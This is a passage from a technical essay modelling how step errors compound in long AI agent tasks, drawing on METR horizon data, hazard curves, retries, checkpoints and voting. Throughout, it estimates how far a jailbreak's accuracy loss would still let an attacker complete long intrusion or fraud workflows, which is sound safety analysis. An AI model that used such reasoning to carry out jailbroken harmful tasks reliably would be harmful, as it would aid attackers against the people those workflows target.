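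The last assumption is independence, meaning that success at one step tells us nothing about the chance of success at the next.

### Failures that come together

Suppose an agent fails every step of 10% of tasks and never makes a mistake on the rest. It finishes 90% of its tasks, regardless of their length. A test on single steps drawn from many tasks would also measure a 90% success rate, but applying the product rule to that rate would wrongly predict a 35% chance of finishing ten steps and a 3% chance of finishing 32.

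The chance of completing the whole task always equals the chance of getting the first step right, times the chance of getting the second right given the first, and so on. For this agent, those chances are 90% for the first step and 100% for every later one. Using the average rate at every step is wrong because success at the first step already shows that the task is one the agent can do.

Real agents are presumably less extreme. The table compares three agents that all get 90% of single steps right on average.

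| How failures are spread | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% step success on every task | 35% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 99% on half the tasks, 81% on the other half | 51% | 36% | 18% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, the tasks that suit the agent account for nearly all its successes at 32 steps. Differences between tasks always raise the success rate on long tasks above what the average per-step success rate predicts, and the gap grows with task length. METR's mixed results for GPT-5 on tasks of similar length suggest that these differences are large.

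However the failures are related, whole-task success is at most the success rate of the weakest step and at least 1 − n(1 − p). For 32 steps at 99%, that range is 68% to 99%, and the product rule, which assumes independent failures, gives 72%. The V-1 designers' weakest-link idea would have been correct if all the parts had tended to fail on the same flights.

The same reasoning applies to averages over jailbreaks, because an attacker normally uses one jailbreak for a whole task. If nine jailbreaks in ten left the model's accuracy unchanged and the tenth removed 77% of it, the average loss would be 7.7%. An attacker who picked one at random and used it for all 32 steps would keep, on average, 90% of the normal chance of success, compared with 8% in the first table in this section. The real losses are spread more evenly than that, but applying the product rule to the average is still likely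 to exaggerate the protection.

Failures can also cluster by kind of step, which is less helpful to an attacker. Suppose a jailbroken agent always fails at one of ten equally common kinds of step and always succeeds at the other nine. If workflows were random mixtures of these kinds, 97% of 32-step workflows would contain at least one step the agent can't do, as the product rule predicts, and retrying wouldn't help with any of those workflows. But a real attacker has a particular goal and perhaps several ways to reach it, and would need only one that avoids the kind of step the agent can't do.

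## Whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on

The product rule assumes that an agent has the same risk of failure at every step. Long tasks are easier than the rule predicts if the risk falls as the work proceeds, and harder if it rises. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether the risk changes, mostly using the same data from METR. The answer affects how much of its time horizon an agent would lose to a jailbreak.

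### Survival and hazard

Statisticians who study how long patients live or machines last use two curves. The survival curve, S(t), gives the chance that a run has not failed by time *t*. The hazard is the failure rate at time *t* among the runs still going. Suppose 100 runs start, and 20 fail in the first hour and 16 in the second. Fewer failed in the second hour, but only 80 were left, so the risk was one in five in both hours.

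Adding up the hazard from the start to time *t* gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and the two curves are linked by

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

With a constant hazard, the chance of having avoided failure so far falls by the same fraction every hour. The product rule is the same model with time measured in steps instead of hours, and its hazard is −ln p per step.

For AI agents, *t* is usually the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR records whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong, and each of its tasks has only one length. Its curves therefore compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones, which is the source of much of the dispute over whether the risk of failure changes during a task.

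### From a constant hazard to a declining one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would take. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks would finish a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

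METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, had a horizon of 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The second is about a quarter of the first, which Ord considered close enough to the third that a constant hazard predicts, given the noise in the data. The constant-hazard curves fitted about as well as METR's own and used one adjustable number instead of two, although Ord hadn't run a formal comparison. People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern, because they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% at that length.

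The curve that METR fits is called log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The hazard declines from the start if β is 1 or less, and rises before declining if β is greater than 1. Reading METR's standard curve as a survival curve therefore implies that the hazard eventually declines, regardless of the data used to fit the curve.

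In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for equipment that wears out or has early faults:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches or compresses the curve, and the shape *k* determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, declines when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. For example, when *k* = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

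Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which means the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Ord accepted this result in February and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The shape values clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people. They hardly changed as models improved, so nearly all of the progress came from changes in the scale parameter.

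The difference is large away from the 50% horizon. An agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks would finish 0.4% of eight-hour tasks under a constant hazard, but 9% with a shape of 0.6. Its 99% horizon would be 3 seconds instead of 52. Ord warns that such figures are deeply uncertain, because a Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the log-logistic curve gives, and the data don't favour either. METR found that the two curves predict results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well.

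Part of the apparent decline in hazard may come from failures on very easy tasks. METR found that agents occasionally fail such tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. A flatter curve looks like a more sharply declining hazard. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the curve steepened enough to lower the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

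### How a mix of tasks imitates a declining hazard

A footnote in Ord's 2025 paper had already raised a more basic problem, which is that combining easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure appear to fall over time even if it is constant within each task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and the other half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent would finish 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. A reader who treated these figures as a single survival curve would conclude that the agent fails 30% of the time in the first hour, but only about 12% of the time per hour between hours four and eight. The apparent risk falls because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

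Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever β is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly METR's curve. Zhao then modeled tasks that differ in difficulty but share the same shape *k*. Under that model, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, so it could be 1 or 2. In a simulation with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the standard fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the values Ord had found persuasive.

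More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the mixture and the declining hazard predict the same success rate at every length.

Tasks of equal length clearly differ in difficulty for AI, but it is hard to say by how much. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but of less than a minute on tasks drawn at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that this gap partly reflects noise in the estimated human times rather than real differences between tasks. The statistician's own model gave recent agents 80% horizons about twice METR's estimates.

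### Running the same task twice

Zhao found a way around the problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as doing a two-hour task once. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks, even with a mix of easy and hard tasks. A two-hour task is riskier than two one-hour runs if the hazard rises within a task, and safer if it declines.

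The chance that two runs of length *t* both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds, so the distance between the two curves gives *k*.

METR has released two partly overlapping sets of run records, covering 170 and 228 tasks. In the first, Zhao estimated a shape between 2.3 and 4.1 for the five best agents, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All five 95% confidence intervals lay above 1, which points to a rising hazard. o3 succeeded on both of two runs of a one-hour task about as often as it succeeded on a single run of a 79-minute task. These estimates used only pairs of runs launched at different times, because runs launched together may share a fault, which would look like a rising hazard.

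The results from the second release are less clear. Nine of the ten best agents had intervals above 1 when Zhao used all pairs of runs. Only five had enough runs at different times for the stricter test, and three of those passed. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten had an interval above 1. No model in either release had an interval entirely below 1, so the test found no declining hazard, though that doesn't rule one out.

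The test also depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. Repeated runs of the same task must be independent, the spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and success rates must follow the log-logistic curve. Interpreting *k* as a change in the risk of failure during a run also requires assuming that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are different in kind, a high *k* may only mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need.

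The estimate of *k* depends mainly on how often repeated runs of the same task agree. According to Zhao, an earlier analysis found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, when independent runs would have given about 60%. An agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others would get an infinite *k*, even if no errors built up during its runs. The high values for the best agents may therefore reflect persistent failure on tasks beyond their ability. Distinguishing this from errors that build up during a run would require running the same task at several lengths.

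### Experiments that follow one task

Sinha and colleagues did this with an artificial task, the running total described in the previous section. In one version, the models received one word per turn and had to give the new total without writing out any reasoning. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest two got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

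The researchers also scored each update separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. This accuracy fell over the run too, so the models were making new errors more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline must come from the length of the conversation. Smaller models did decline, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the large models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record full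 of mistakes with more mistakes.

Reasoning seems to remove the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern of errors. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have worked out each turn afresh. Telling models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma at first but filled the context window sooner, and it made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models.

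The much longer runs by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the previous section came from a different test, which gave the models all the words in a single turn. Each reported length is the longest list the model got right at least 80% of the time. If the risk of failure were constant, it would be about one in 10,000 per step for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude. The test shows how reliable reasoning models can be, but not whether their risk changed during a run.

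Self-conditioning can't make things worse in a task that a single error ruins, because such a task is already lost when the effect begins. It matters in workflows that survive an error, where the agent continues with the mistake in its history. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

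An error the agent has fixed may have the opposite effect. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 57% of later errors overall. Part of this gap may arise because certain types of error are always easy to fix.

The risk can also change for one part of a task and not another. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, process a ledger for 400 steps. The model had to keep count of the records, do a small calculation and spot records it had already seen. It never lost count in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on the calculations was roughly stable. The hazard of an error in spotting repeats rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase was built into the task, since a repeat from 300 steps earlier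 can only occur late. But the model also mistook new records for old ones more often, once in the first half of all the runs and 39 times in the second.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every step. The model lost count in all 20 runs, but its calculations were almost as accurate as before. A short reminder of the correct count before each step prevented the errors. Many jailbreaks also add a lot of text, so they might reduce an agent's ability to keep track of its work more than its ability to answer single questions. An exam wouldn't detect that. This is a guess from one small model, and the inserted text wasn't a jailbreak.

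Reasoning models can keep track of intermediate results for longer. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute a digital fingerprint of a text through 196 calls to simple tools. The model had to copy four large numbers correctly from call to call, and one wrong digit would make the result wrong. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those (62%) were exactly right. A success rate of 99% per call would predict 14%.

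Another 71 runs on that service never produced an answer, and nearly half of those stopped within the first 24 calls. Across all the runs, the hazard seems to start high and then decline, but at least some of that decline probably comes from mixing good set-ups with bad ones, just as it would from mixing easy and hard tasks. The runs include abandoned development runs, and Pai and Xian found that success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Several failed runs also skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure, which would be unexpected if the hazard were constant or changed smoothly.

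These experiments, which used models from 2025 or earlier, suggest that the risk of failure commonly rises as a task goes on in models that answer without reasoning. It rises much less, or perhaps not at all, in models that reason, as today's agents do.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

In 2010, robotics researchers worked out how bad this kind of compounding can get. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε in situations like those the expert encountered. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that over a task of *T* steps, its expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

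T² × ε

when each step costs at most 1. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the task is about T × ε. After that mistake, a self-driving car, say, may be in a part of the road that no expert ever drove on, and it may then go wrong at all of the remaining steps, of which there can be nearly *T*. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, independent mistakes would cost 0.1 on average, while the bound allows a cost of 10.

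*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes when the loss stays lower. If an expert who took over after any mistake could limit the extra loss to *u*, and the program's error rate is ε in the situations it gets itself into, the bound becomes u × T × ε, which grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. In the paper's training method, the program acts, the expert marks the right action in each resulting situation, and the program trains on these examples too.

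The quadratic bound is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying can also achieve linear growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, the standard training objective of language models, and applies the same learned rule at every step. This result assumes an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks brought no extra loss of performance after they put the scores on a common scale.

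The bound is on the total loss over all steps, so it applies better to a fraud scheme in which every bad step reduces the earnings than to an intrusion that either works or doesn't.

### What the shape means for a capability loss

Suppose a jailbreak multiplies the hazard by *m* throughout a task. The cumulative hazard is then *m* times as large, and the chance of success on that task falls from S to

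S^m

Multiplying the hazard by the same factor, *m*, throughout a task has the same effect on the overall chance of success whether most of the risk comes early or late. Doubling the hazard, for example, turns an 80% chance into 64% and a 50% chance into 25%. When every step is equally risky, *m* is the ratio ln p′ ÷ ln p from the previous section.

The time horizon does depend on the curve's shape. With a Weibull curve of shape k, multiplying the hazard by m shortens every horizon by a factor of m^(1/k). The table shows the effect of doubling the hazard, and how long it would take to make up the loss if horizons double every 3.6 months.

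| Shape of the hazard | Horizon shrinks by a factor of | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Declining (k = 0.6) | 3.2 | 6.0 months |
| Constant (k = 1) | 2.0 | 3.6 months |
| Rising (k = 2) | 1.4 | 1.8 months |

If the risk of failure at each step falls as a task goes on, long tasks are only slightly riskier than short ones, so an agent that has lost some capability must take on much shorter tasks to regain its old success rate. A small cut in length is enough if the risk rises, because it removes the steps where failure is most likely.

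Ord's 2025 remark that halving the hazard would double every time horizon is exactly true only if the hazard is constant. At *k* = 0.6, halving the hazard would more than triple the horizons. With METR's log-logistic curve, the factor also depends on the success rate. For β = 1, doubling the hazard divides the 50% horizon by 2.4 and the 80% horizon by 2.1.

Putting Hamilton's 0.6 into this formula would be a mistake, however, because that value describes a mixture of tasks, and the rule S^m applies to each task separately. Doubling the hazard halves the success rate of an agent that has a 50% chance on every task, but it doesn't change the success rate of an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

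Zhao's comparison of repeated runs gives a better estimate. Doubling the hazard squares the chance of success on each task, and this squared chance is also the chance that two independent runs both succeed. So the rate at which a normal agent succeeds in both of two runs predicts the single-run success rate of an agent whose hazard has doubled on every task. This method requires no assumption about how the risk changes within a run. For the best agents in the two releases, Zhao's estimates from all pairs of runs imply that a doubled hazard would shorten the horizon by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

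Quadrupling the hazard corresponds to requiring four successes in a row instead of one. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which this requirement made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. With a constant hazard, the horizon would be 4 times shorter, and with a shape parameter of 0.6 it would be 10 times shorter. By this measure, a jailbreak would shorten agents' horizons much less than either of Ord's models implies.

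The two-run comparison assumes that a jailbreak multiplies the existing risk of failure, so an agent would still rarely fail the tasks it rarely failed before. A jailbreak may instead add new errors to every task. If it added a 5% risk of failure per hour, an agent that had always finished a certain ten-hour task would finish it only about 60% of the time, but the comparison would have predicted no loss.

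## How noticing and repairing errors changes the result

Most of the formulas so far treat a wrong step as final. Under that assumption, in the ten-step example from the beginning, where a jailbreak lowers the step success rate from 90% to 81%, the chance of finishing falls from 35% to 12%. Noticing and repairing errors can change this result a great deal.

### Retries and checkpoints

Suppose the agent notices every wrong step and can try each step up to *r* times. If the tries are independent, a step fails only when all *r* of them fail, so

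S = (1 − (1 − p)ʳ)ⁿ

With two tries per step, the agent finishes 90% of the time in normal use and 69% after the jailbreak. With three, those rates rise to 99% and 93%, so the loss from the jailbreak shrinks from two thirds to about 6%.

With unlimited tries the agent always finishes, and the jailbreak only adds work. The amount depends on how far back the agent has to go after a failure. If the harness saves a checkpoint after every step, the agent repeats only the failed step, and the task takes n/p step attempts on average.

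Without checkpoints, a failure may send the agent back to the start. To complete a given step, it must first get through all the earlier ones and then attempt this one, and it has to do all of that 1/p times on average. The expected number of step attempts is then

1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ = (p⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ (1 − p)

The expected total is even higher if the error shows only at the end, for example when a finished program fails its tests. Every run then takes *n* steps, so the expected total is n/pⁿ. The table gives the expected number of step attempts before and after the jailbreak.

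| What a failure costs | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failed step | 11 → 12 | 36 → 40 |
| Start again at once | 19 → 38 | 281 → 4,460 |
| Finish the run, then start again | 29 → 82 | 932 → 27,100 |

With a checkpoint after every step, the jailbreak adds 11% to the work, however long the task is. If each failure means starting again, the jailbreak doubles the work on a ten-step task and multiplies it by 16 on a 32-step task. A checkpoint after every eighth step of the 32-step task limits the increase to about 75%, from 53 attempts to 93.

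A checkpoint is only useful if the saved work is right. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent coding agents work that an earlier agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. The new agents received the original request and no hint that anything was wrong. Their success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch on one set of programming tasks, and 21 to 35 points lower on a set of command-line tasks.

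In the programming tasks, the median inherited state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. But in 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the agent, the same tests failed at the end as at the start. These agents passed most of those tests when they began with a clean copy. They had mostly accepted the earlier work instead of checking it against the request. An agent that resumes from a checkpoint containing a hidden error may therefore do worse than one that starts over.

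The best place to restart a failed task is probably just before the error, if that point can be found. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested restarting a computer-use agent from different points in tasks it had failed, including the beginning and the step before it first went wrong. The paper reports that going back to the right point makes better use of a limited number of retries.

### When some errors go unnoticed

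Now suppose that the agent catches only a share *c* of its errors and that each error it misses ruins the task. A try can then end in three ways. It is right with probability p, wrong but caught with probability (1 − p)c, and wrong and missed with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). A caught error just leads to another try. The probability that the agent eventually gets the step right is therefore

p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)c)

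The next table uses this in place of *p* and assumes unlimited retries. The horizons are in steps, for a 50% chance of success.

| Errors caught | S, normal | S, jailbroken | Horizon, normal | Horizon, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 12% | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 58% | 33% | 13 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 63 | 30 |
| All | 100% | 100% | no limit | no limit |

Catching 90% of errors protects the ten-step task well. The jailbreak still halves the horizon, though, just as it does for an agent that catches nothing. The odds of a missed error at a step, relative to a right answer, are

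(1 − c) × (1 − p) ÷ p

Detection multiplies these odds by 1 − c both before and after the jailbreak, so it makes the agent more reliable without changing the relative damage much. This agent can still reliably finish ten steps because ten is far below its limit, but the longest task it can manage is still only about half as long as before the jailbreak.

The result gets worse if the jailbreak also makes the agent less likely to notice mistakes. If the share it catches falls from 90% to 80%, success on the ten-step task drops to 63% instead of 79%, and the horizon drops to 15 steps, about a quarter of its normal length. This ten-point fall doubles the share of errors the agent misses, which does as much harm as doubling the error rate. The same fall does the most harm to an agent that is normally very good at catching mistakes.

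Some evidence suggests that noticing errors is a separate ability from avoiding them. *Recovery-Bench*, a benchmark that starts agents in the middle of failed runs, found that GPT-5 did relatively poorly on terminal tasks from a clean start but much better when it had to recover from earlier mistakes. A jailbreak could in principle damage one ability without affecting the other.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that models can also have the ability to correct errors and not use it. Tsui put identical errors either into a model's own unfinished answer or into the user's message. On average, 14 open models that don't reason before answering corrected errors in their own answers only about a third as often as the same errors in the user's message. The gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4, which corrected its own errors about 59% as often. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed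 most of the gap in the open models, so they already had the knowledge to correct themselves.

Tsui traces this to training data. The examples used to train ordinary chat models contain almost no self-corrections, while those written by reasoning models are full of them. Most of today's agents reason, so they probably have a smaller blind spot. But if one word can restore so much self-correction, a long and strange jailbreak might suppress some of it, lowering *c* as well as *p*. A test of single answers wouldn't separate this effect from other causes of error.

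Error signals from outside the model should be harder for a jailbreak to damage. A compiler, for example, reports the same error whether or not someone has jailbroken the model that wrote the code. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that models don't reliably improve their own reasoning without such outside signals. Harnesses can also check for signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating itself. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor that used only basic data about each step, and took microseconds to run, detected 71% of failures when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms. If a monitor caught 71% of wrong steps, the ten-step task would succeed 73% of the time in normal use and 52% after the jailbreak. These estimates are rough because the 71% figure is for detecting failing runs, not single errors.

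### The general model

Retries and missed errors are both special cases of an absorbing Markov chain. In this model, a run moves at random between states until it reaches one it can't leave, here success or failure, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. A matrix *Q* holds the chances of moving between the temporary states, and a column *R* holds the chances of going straight from each one to success. The fundamental matrix

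N = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + …

gives the average number of visits to each temporary state before the run ends. (*I* is the identity matrix.) Multiplying *N* by *R* gives the probability of eventual success from each state.

For a single step with imperfect detection, two temporary states are enough: working on the step, and having just made an error. From the working state, the agent succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise moves to the error state. From there it returns to work with probability *c* and otherwise fails for good. So *Q* has the rows (0, 1 − p) and (c, 0), *R* has the entries *p* and 0, and the first row of *N* is

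(1, 1 − p) ÷ (1 − (1 − p)c)

Multiplying this by *R* gives the same formula as before. With a step success rate of 81% and 90% of errors caught, the agent averages 1.21 attempts and 0.23 errors per step.

The general form lets one add states, such as an error that surfaces only later or a loop the agent may get stuck in. It also shows where a capability loss reduces overall success most. The effect of a small change in one state is roughly the number of visits to that state multiplied by how much the change lowers the chance of finishing at each visit. A jailbreak that slightly impaired debugging would therefore matter little in a workflow that rarely needed debugging.

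In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) built software that fits such a chain to records of agent runs. It groups similar steps into states, counts the moves between them, and tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next one. They tried it on seven sets of simulated runs, fitting each chain to 200 runs and checking it against 200 others. The predicted chance of having succeeded by a given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points.

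However, Tran-Truong and Le generated those runs from absorbing Markov chains. The test shows that the software can recover a chain when there is one, and they say it doesn't show that real agents behave this way. One reason to doubt that they do is the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, in which the chance of an error depended on how many errors the model had already made. One could add the number of past errors to the state, but the chain would then have many more states and need many more runs to fit.

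### Voting, and steps that fail every time

Unlike retrying, voting doesn't require someone or something to notice the error. The agent does the same step several times and takes the most common answer. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann analysed how to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by running copies in parallel and taking the majority result.

If errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This assumes the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree. In the ten-step example, majority voting at each step raises success from 35% to 75% in normal use and from 12% to 37% after the jailbreak. Retries with perfect error detection raise success more, but voting works without detecting errors.

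Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further with a system called MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made a separate call to the model for each move, giving it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It then sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If all wrong answers agree, the winner is right with probability

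1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

The vote lead needed for a given overall success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering and made roughly one error in a thousand moves. A lead of three votes was enough for MAKER to get every move in the puzzle right.

The formula implies that an agent can make up for a capability loss by taking about twice as many votes, even over a million steps. For a 90% chance of finishing the same puzzle, an agent with a 90% step success rate would need a lead of 8 votes, or about 10 votes per step on average. If a jailbreak lowered that rate to 81%, the agent would need a lead of 12, or about 19 votes per step. Without voting, it would have no realistic chance of finishing at either rate.

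These figures assume that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running 10,000 sampled moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. On the full puzzle, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away answers that were very long or badly formatted, both signs of faulty reasoning, removed some of these repeated errors.

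The puzzle is also unusually well suited to voting. The prompt supplied the strategy, each move was tiny, and answers could be compared by exact match. Two pages of code or two experimental plans would almost never match word for word, so voting on them would require a way to judge which answers are equivalent. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves each call makes, for a similar reason.

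*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a simple puzzle on which the same voting rule fails. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of coloured pieces must swap places. Versions with 11, 13 and 15 pieces a side take 143, 195 and 255 moves, far fewer than the million moves of the Hanoi puzzle. With a lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the 11-piece version 76% of the time and never solved the 13-piece version.

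Most moves had an error rate near zero, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time, typically because it dropped one piece when writing out a long row of identical pieces. On those moves, adding votes makes errors more likely, because the wrong answer is the most common one. GPT-5.2 with voting never solved the 15-piece version because of one bad step, but it solved the 16-piece version, which takes 33 more moves, 96% of the time.

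The moves behind these persistent failures weren't always beyond the model's ability. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the 15-piece version right half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward. LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, builds on this. If the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and those predictions are used in the vote. This raised success from 0% to 76% for o4-mini with 13 pieces, and from 0% to 100% for GPT-5.2 with 15, but used about five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. Different models also tended to fail on different moves, which suggests that mixing models would help.

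How much the added errors hurt a jailbroken agent depends heavily on whether they are random or persistent. Suppose the agent's normal errors are random, and it can notice them and retry without limit. If the nine extra points of error are also random, it still finishes every ten-step task. If they come from steps that the jailbroken model gets wrong on every try, it finishes only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰), however often it retries. A model that sometimes loses track of its reasoning in a long prompt would make mostly random errors, while one that misreads a disguised technical term would probably misread it again when it retries. The published accuracy scores don't show which errors are random and which are persistent.

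Repeating the whole task doesn't fix persistent failures, and it only helps if someone can recognise which attempt succeeded. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a study of ten agents in which sampling more attempts didn't reliably improve results, partly because the agents couldn't tell which ones had worked.

### How often agents repair their errors

Measured repair rates vary widely. *When to Intervene?* has the largest set of detailed figures, covering 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs of desktop and web tasks. Two AI models marked each error and whether the agent fixed it, and three researchers checked every label. *ReflectPO* (2026) used an AI judge to do the same for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks that involve calling software tools. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) instead injected hardware faults to cause errors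 and counted how often the agent still completed the task.

| Source | Agent and errors | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| *When to Intervene?* | Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop tasks | 66% |
| *When to Intervene?* | Kimi K2.5, desktop tasks | 61% |
| *When to Intervene?* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop tasks | 46% |
| *When to Intervene?* | GPT-5, web tasks | 33% |
| *ReflectPO* | Qwen3-8B, tool use | 19% |
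| *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* | Several models, garbled tool calls | 3–26% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks, harnesses and definitions differ. But the three desktop agents did largely the same tasks, and on those where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still repaired about 21 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these models are from 2025 or early 2026, so the best current agents may well do better.

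In the hardware study, agents repaired garbled calls after noticing that the change they wanted hadn't happened or after comparing the call with the tool's specification. No agent recovered when a fault made the model produce large amounts of meaningless text, because the test software ended the run as soon as a turn contained no valid action. Different test software could have prompted the model again instead.

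Agents tend to repair errors quickly if they repair them at all. In *When to Intervene?*, the median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. When agents visibly recognised an error, they usually did so within about one step. A few repairs took far longer, up to 78 steps.

Errors that end in failure follow quite a different pattern. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by agents built on seven models, mostly from 2025. Half the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and passed the point of no return by about step 12, but the first outward sign of trouble typically appeared only around step 16. The researchers placed these points in hindsight, and "no return" means only that the agent didn't recover. Still, the two studies together suggest that agents fix most of the errors they notice immediately,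 but often notice the others too late to fix them.

Finding an error doesn't guarantee a good repair. *ParaRecover* (2026) tested models on tasks that run several tool calls at once, and found them fairly good at locating errors but poor at planning an efficient way forward. Their new plans still completed more than 89% of the tasks, but made many redundant calls. This is roughly what the retry formulas predict for an agent with many tries, where errors add work more than they reduce the chance of success.

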